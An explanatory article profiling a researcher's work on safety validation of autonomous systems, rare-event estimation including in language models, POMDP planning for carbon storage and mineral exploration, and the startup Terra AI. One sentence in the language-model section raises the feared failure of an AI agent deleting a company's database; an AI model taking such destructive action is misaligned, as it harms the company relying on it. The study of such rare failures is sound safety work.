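1. Train the model on ordinary disturbances.
2. Request disturbances at various levels between the current threshold and failure.
3. Simulate them and measure how close each one really came.
4. Move the threshold to the level that the worst 30% or 50% of the new runs reached.
5. Retrain on all runs so far that meet the previous threshold, and repeat until the threshold reaches failure.

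The team tried this on five problems. The largest involved an autopilot that keeps an F-16 from hitting the ground. The aircraft starts at 600 feet, rolled to one side and pointing 30 degrees down. The disturbances are errors in six measurements at each of 200 time steps, so each run requires choosing 1,200 numbers.

The researchers also needed a large set of ordinary runs to know what the failures should look like. For a simulated lunar lander that misses its pad about once in 1.8 million attempts, this took two billion runs and 520 days of computing time. The diffusion method was limited to 100,000 runs, and ordinary sampling would probably produce no misses in that many. Delecki and colleagues report that the diffusion method's samples matched the real failures more closely, and covered more kinds of failure, than those from adaptive stress testing or the cross-entropy method.

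Researchers have since used diffusion models to generate sensor errors that make a simulated car crash. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), up to 21.34% of the generated samples ended in a collision, a high rate for a rare event. The cross-entropy method had a higher crash rate in one of the scenarios, but it produced too many crashes of a rare type and too few of the common ones.

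### Perception errors that cause collisions

Corso pursued his interest in testing components in the 2022 paper with Katz, who contributed equally. Engineers usually train a perception system to make its average error small, but some errors are much more dangerous than others. Suppose a pendulum is tipping to the right. If the camera system overestimates the tilt, the controller still pushes the pendulum back, but if the system estimates that the pendulum is upright, the controller does nothing and the pendulum falls.

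Corso and colleagues define a risk function ρ(s, ε), which is the future cost of making perception error ε in state s, given how the controller will react. It can be an average over all outcomes or only over the worst ones. They used it in two ways. One was to add the risk to the quantity that training minimizes:

new loss = ordinary loss + λρ(s, ε)

Here λ sets how much the risk matters. The other was to collect more training images in the states where accuracy matters most, using the weight

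w(s) = max ρ(s, ε) − ρ(s, 0)

This is the risk of the worst possible error minus the risk of no error. If a collision is unavoidable, the two risks are equal and the weight is zero, because better perception would not help. The weight is highest when there is just enough time to avoid a collision.

On the pendulum, the risk term raised the average time before failure from 234 steps to 492, out of a maximum of 500. In a separate test with only 50 training examples, choosing the examples by weight raised the average from 152 steps to 500.

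The main test used a camera system that looks for other aircraft and reports them to a collision avoidance controller. The team trained three networks for each method and simulated 1,000 encounters, all of which would end in a near mid-air collision if neither aircraft reacted. The risk term alone helped slightly. Choosing the training images by risk cut near collisions by 33%, and both techniques together cut them by 37%.

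All the aircraft flew in straight lines unless the controller intervened, so the size of the improvement may differ in real traffic. The method also assumes that the perception system treats each moment separately, while many real trackers combine information over time. Corso and colleagues say that the method does not guarantee safety and that a system designed this way still needs separate validation.

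### Measuring reliability

In the 2023 assessment, Corso and colleagues asked whether a model that does well on one test of reliability also does well on others. They measured five properties:

| Property | What it measures |
|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | Accuracy on new images similar to the training images |
| Distribution-shift robustness | How much of that accuracy remains when conditions change |
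| Adversarial robustness | How much remains when an attacker makes small changes to the images |
| Calibration | Whether the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Whether the model can flag images that it was never meant to handle |

They collected 234 existing models and trained 287 more. The models had to identify animals in wildlife photographs, land use in satellite images, or cancer in tissue samples.

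For most pairs of properties, differences in one explained less than 20% of the variation in the other, so a buyer who checks only a model's accuracy learns little about how it will handle an attack or an unfamiliar image. However, models that coped well with changed conditions also tended to be better calibrated.

Each property has a score from 0 to 1, and the model's overall reliability is the average of the five scores. Combining several models raised the best overall score by 0.12 on average, and starting from a large pre-trained model raised it by about 0.08. Training on adversarial examples was the only method that consistently improved resistance to attack, but it reduced accuracy on the wildlife photographs.

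An average can hide a serious weakness. A model that scores 0.95 on four properties and 0.05 on adversarial robustness averages 0.77, the same as a model that scores 0.77 on all five. Corso and colleagues acknowledge that averaging loses detail. They also say that safety is a property of the whole system and the setting where people use it, so a component's scores cannot establish safety.

Corso and his co-authors chose the paper's five properties using guidance from bodies such as the European Commission and the OECD. They did not set passing scores, because the acceptable failure rate depends on the use. They proposed realistic challenge problems in which researchers would build whole systems around a model and find out how reliable it needs to be. The results could inform regulation. They expected much of the work on deploying large pre-trained models fairly and securely to fall to policy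 and governance. Corso had already suggested in the Stanford AI Lab post that outside organizations could use black-box tests for regulation.

### Road records and language models

Self-driving cars now have a substantial record on real roads. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This evidence does not depend on a simulator or on assumed probabilities, although Waymo did the analysis itself. But it became available only after the cars were carrying passengers, and simulation is meant to find dangerous faults before then.

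Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) also estimate the probability of rare failures, but in language models, in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They adjust a copy of a model so that it produces a chosen rare output more often, then weight each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Corso used the same correction for the pendulum, but they do not cite him, and the method, importance sampling, is much older than either paper.

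They tested 319 rare events on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. Most of the events were a particular word appearing in a short passage, because they could calculate the true probability independently. For words with a probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, in passages of 50 tokens (words or parts of words), the method needed about 1,100 samples on GPT-2 Small to put 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the truth, while ordinary sampling needed about 92 million. Even including the computation used to adjust the copy, the method took less than 1/800 as much computation as ordinary sampling.

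Yang and colleagues worry about failures like an AI agent deleting a company's database, where nobody knows the true probability to check an estimate against. They also warn of the problem that Corso's team had with the pendulum. If the copy rarely produces some of the ways an event can happen, the estimate can look stable and still be far too low.

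## What has he done since leaving his Stanford post?

Corso co-founded Terra AI in 2023, a year before his postdoctoral post ended. On his home page, he says his team models mineral exploration, geothermal and carbon storage projects as large partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs) and builds its own programs to solve them.

### Making decisions about hidden ground

A POMDP describes a series of decisions by someone who can't see the true state of the world. For a mining company, it works like this:

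1. The *state* is what lies underground, which the company doesn't know.
2. The company has a *belief*, which gives a probability to each possible state.
3. It chooses an *action*, such as drilling a test hole, developing the site or walking away. Each action has a cost or a reward.
4. The action produces an *observation*, such as a rock sample, which may be misleading.
5. The company updates its belief and chooses again.

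Suppose that a prospect has a 20% chance of holding ore worth 100, and that developing it costs 30. A fully reliable test drill costs 5. The average results are:

Develop immediately: 0.2 × 100 − 30 = −10

Walk away: 0

Test first: 0.2 × (100 − 30) − 5 = 9

Testing first is best because the company then pays for development only if it finds ore. If the test cost more than 14, walking away would be better.

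Real tests make mistakes. If this one is right 80% of the time, whether or not there is ore, a positive result raises the probability of ore to

(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5

Developing the site is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 30 = 20. A positive result comes up 32% of the time, so testing first is worth 0.32 × 20 − 5 = 1.4. After a negative result, the probability of ore falls to about 6% and the company should abandon the site.

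The company could also pay for a second test before deciding. The value of the first test then depends on what the company would do after each result of the second. With dozens of possible drill sites, there are too many sequences to work out by hand, so researchers use programs called POMDP solvers to search for a good plan.

### Storing carbon dioxide

Corso first applied POMDPs to an underground problem, carbon storage. Companies can store carbon dioxide by injecting it into saline aquifers, layers of porous rock filled with salt water. Engineers know much less about these aquifers than about oil fields, and a bad decision can cause leaks or earthquakes.

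In *A POMDP Model for Safe Geological Carbon Sequestration* (2022), Corso, Zechner and colleagues modeled a simplified two-dimensional reservoir. Carbon dioxide rises and collects under domes in the rock above. When one dome is full, the gas spills into the next, and if it reaches a fault at the edge of the reservoir, it leaks. The planner chooses where to drill, how fast to inject, when to take measurements and when to stop. It is rewarded for trapped gas and penalized for leaks and for taking measurements.

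The team compared five approaches on ten randomly generated reservoirs:

| Approach | Reservoirs that leaked | Average share of capacity filled |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 1 | 8% |
| Plan for a single best guess about the rock | 5 | 70% |
| Expert rule: measure every three steps and inject while a leak seems impossible | 1 | 82% |
| POMDP solver with a basic belief update | 2 | 58% |
| POMDP solver with an improved belief update | 0 | 27% |

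The improved solver earned the highest reward, but it avoided leaks partly by storing very little. The expert rule stored three times as much and leaked once. Which plan is better depends on how heavily the reward penalizes a leak. Ten reservoirs are also too few to establish safety. By the calculation used for safe driving runs, no leaks in ten trials rules out only leak rates above about 26%.

The two solvers differ in how they update their estimates of the reservoir. The basic version keeps a collection of possible reservoirs and discards those that fit the measurements badly. Soon only a few are left, and its estimate becomes overconfident. The improved version generates new candidates close to those that fit, using importance sampling, a method Corso also used to estimate failure rates.

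In *Optimizing Carbon Storage Operations for Long-Term Safety*, Wang, Corso and colleagues (2023) moved to a three-dimensional aquifer, with 30 years of injection followed by 500 years of monitoring. A conventional flow simulation takes minutes to hours, which is too slow for a planner that needs thousands of them. So the team trained neural networks, called surrogate models, that imitate the simulator and run about a thousand times faster.

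Across ten simulated aquifers, the planner's choices let 87% less carbon dioxide escape than the experts' choices, and trapped 4% more. The planner could also drill a well just for monitoring. Without that option, the average leak rose from 0.9 to 1.6 megatons.

However, the better surrogate's typical error in predicting leaked gas was 2.3 megatons, more than the average leak in either case. A less accurate surrogate led to clearly worse plans. Wang and colleagues advise operators to check any plan on a more accurate simulator before carrying it out.

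### Paying for geothermal data

Before building an expensive plant, a geothermal developer has to decide which measurements are worth buying. In *Sequentially optimized data acquisition for a geothermal reservoir*, Corso, Chiotoroiu and colleagues (2024) treated this as a sequence of choices, in which each result can change what to measure next.

A companion paper by Clemens, Chiotoroiu and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence-Centric Low-Enthalpy Geothermal Field Development Planning* (2024), extends the approach to the whole project. The planner can recommend a set of measurements, a way to develop the field, or not investing. The surface facilities alone would cost between €255 million and €500 million.

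The paper includes nine measurement strategies from human experts. The best had an expected value of €107 million, with five measurements costing €2 million. The worst had an expected value of €68 million, with eight measurements costing €37 million. If these values are net of measurement costs, adding the costs back gives between €101 million and €113 million for all nine strategies, so the extra information from the expensive strategies did little to improve the final decision.

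### BetaZero

Most POMDP solvers need rules of thumb, written separately for each problem, to tell them which actions are worth considering. Moss, Corso and colleagues (2023), in *BetaZero*, replaced these rules with a neural network. They adapted AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program that taught itself chess and Go. AlphaZero can see the whole board, whereas BetaZero has to plan from a belief about what it can't see:

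1. In simulation, a tree search tries out sequences of actions and updates the belief after each simulated observation.
2. A neural network learns from these searches to predict which actions are promising and how much reward will follow.
3. The next round of searches uses the network to skip poor actions and to avoid simulating every sequence to its end.
4. After several rounds, the trained network guides a short search before each real decision.

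The network receives the average and standard deviation of each uncertain quantity instead of the full belief. The standard deviation measures how uncertain the planner is. In a test on a simpler problem, the network learned poorly when it received only the averages.

One test simulated a search for minerals. The planner could drill at various points on a 32-by-32 grid, paying for each hole, and then had to decide whether to mine or abandon the site. The table shows the average reward over 100 runs, with its standard error:

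| Planner | Average reward |
|---|---|
| BetaZero | 10.67 ± 2.25 |
| POMCPOW, an existing solver, with hand-written rules | 9.43 ± 2.19 |
| POMCPOW without the rules | 5.38 ± 2.15 |

An estimate of the best possible result, which used information hidden from the planners, was 11.90. BetaZero's lead over the solver with hand-written rules is smaller than the standard error of either result, so this test doesn't show that it plans better. Its advantage is that nobody had to write rules for it. After about six hours of training, it learned to drill where the ore was both uncertain and potentially valuable, a strategy experts had already written into the rules for this problem.

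BetaZero still needs an accurate model of how the ground might look and how measurements relate to it. According to his list of *Publications*, Corso also worked on a 2024 successor, ConstrainedZero, which plans under a limit on the probability of failure.

### What carried over from safety testing

Both kinds of work depend on simulation because real trials would be too dangerous or take too long. A carbon leak, for example, might appear only centuries after injection. Both also have to account for rare, serious events, and they rely on assumed probabilities. In the drilling example, if the real chance of ore is 5% instead of 20%, buying the fully reliable test loses 1.5 on average, but a company that believed the 20% figure would still buy it.

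The main difference is that in adaptive stress testing, the algorithm controls the environment and searches for ways to make the car crash, while in a drilling plan it makes the company's own choices and there is no adversary. The goal is also broader. A parked car satisfies a rule against collisions, and a carbon project that never injects gas will never leak, but nobody would pay for that project. The planner therefore has to weigh safety against value, which is why the cautious solver's 27% matters.

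Jef Caers, a Stanford geoscientist who worked on the carbon storage and BetaZero papers, has brought the idea of falsification into mining. In Canadian Mining Journal's *AI could cut mineral exploration drilling by fivefold, says Stanford's Jef Caers*, he argues that companies usually drill based on a single model of the ground, and waste many holes if it is wrong. He would first drill where a hole could disprove the geologists' hypotheses, and only then measure how much ore there is. This is similar to how a safety tester looks for a counterexample to the claim that a car is safe.

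### Terra AI

Corso met John Mern, Terra AI's chief executive, when both were doctoral students in Kochenderfer's laboratory. Mern had built drones and satellites at Boeing and later ran drilling programs at KoBold Metals, a mineral exploration startup. According to YesPress, a website of company profiles, Markus Zechner is a third co-founder and runs the reservoir business. Zechner worked with Corso on the carbon storage and geothermal papers.

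Corso told Cerebral Valley in 2025 that he saw hard technical problems in minerals and clean energy and that "no one from the AI world was showing up to solve them". He and Mern wanted to put their research into use, which was difficult with a university's limited resources. They said the cost of bringing a new ton of copper from discovery to market, adjusted for inflation, had risen sixteenfold since 1996, and blamed the work that comes before mining.

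The company's software has two main parts. The first is a diffusion model, the kind of neural network that Corso and Delecki used to sample failures. It takes drill cores, geological records and geophysical measurements and generates tens of thousands of possible 3D models of the ground. Where these 3D models agree, the company can be more confident about what is there. Terra AI's staff then ask the customer's geologists whether the models look reasonable.

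The second part recommends what to do next, such as where to drill or whether to abandon the site. It combines tree search with reinforcement learning, as BetaZero does, and uses surrogate models to predict the results of each choice. The founders say their surrogates run 100,000 times faster than conventional simulations.

Terra AI works for companies that own mines or exploration rights, and for energy companies planning carbon storage. It doesn't own any mines or exploration rights itself. By the time of the 2025 interview, it had about 10 staff and had run four pilot projects. The founders wanted to reach 15 to 20 contracts a year within about a year.

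The company raised $3.4 million in seed funding in 2023, according to InvestMETS's *Silicon Valley mining software firm raises $20m*. The investors included Khosla Ventures, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm. InvestMETS also lists the mining company Rio Tinto as an investor in that round, but YesPress dates Rio Tinto's investment to 2025. Rio Tinto is also a customer.

Axios (2026) reported on June 3 that Terra AI had closed a $20 million Series A, again led by Khosla Ventures. BHP Ventures, the investment arm of the mining company BHP, also invested. Terra AI (2026) said it would use the money to develop its geological models and sell them more widely for mining, geothermal energy and carbon storage. It said its number of customers was growing but gave no figure. Mern told InvestMETS that BHP is also a customer, so two of the company's investors buy its product.

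The published evidence that the product works comes mainly from the company and its customers. In *AI-Enabled Mineral Exploration* (2026), Mern reports that the software needed only about 45% of the drilling to produce a resource estimate comparable to a conventional one for a copper deposit with a complicated structure. The published numbers come from a synthetic deposit that keeps the proportions of the real results, and one deposit can't show how much drilling the method would save elsewhere.

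OMV, an Austrian energy company that helped fund the BetaZero research, says that using the software to plan carbon storage in Norway increased the project's value by 25%, according to Globuc's *How OMV Uses AI to Power Better Decisions*. The founders told Cerebral Valley that they had identified several million tons of possible new resources at an aging copper mine.

Fully measuring a deposit takes about 12 years after its discovery, and Terra AI's founders aim to cut that by 40%. Mern has also said that the software could halve the average of 17 years it takes to develop a mine, according to an article on the University of Utah's website. The company is too young to have followed a deposit through either process.

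### The validation textbook and his Stanford position

Corso has kept working on safety validation, co-writing the textbook *Algorithms for Validation* with Kochenderfer, Katz and Moss. The book is for advanced undergraduates and graduate students, and brings methods from several fields into one framework. It follows two textbooks by Kochenderfer and his co-authors, *Algorithms for Optimization* (2019) and *Algorithms for Decision Making* (2022).

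The book covers falsification and failure probability estimation, the subjects of much of Corso's own research. It includes formal proof as well as black-box testing, through reachability analysis, which calculates all the states a system could enter and can prove that none is unsafe if the model is right. Other parts deal with explaining a system's behavior and with runtime monitoring, which checks a system while it operates.

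A bookseller lists *Algorithms for Validation* (2026) as a 442-page hardback from MIT Press, due around November 10, 2026. The authors offer a free preview online. A speaker at JuliaCon (2025), a conference on the Julia programming language, used methods from the book to test a simulated aircraft collision avoidance system.

Valgo, a company that estimates losses for insurers of autonomous machines, features the textbook on its page *Risk quantification for insurance of physical AI*, along with the 2024 paper on sampling failures with diffusion models. Insurers have no long history of claims for these machines, so Valgo uses simulations to estimate what accidents will cost. These estimates require the probability of failure as well as examples of crashes. Corso's *Bio* doesn't mention a role at Valgo.

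His visiting post at Stanford is in aeronautics and astronautics. The university also lists him as a research affiliate in Earth and planetary sciences and at its Center for International Security and Cooperation.
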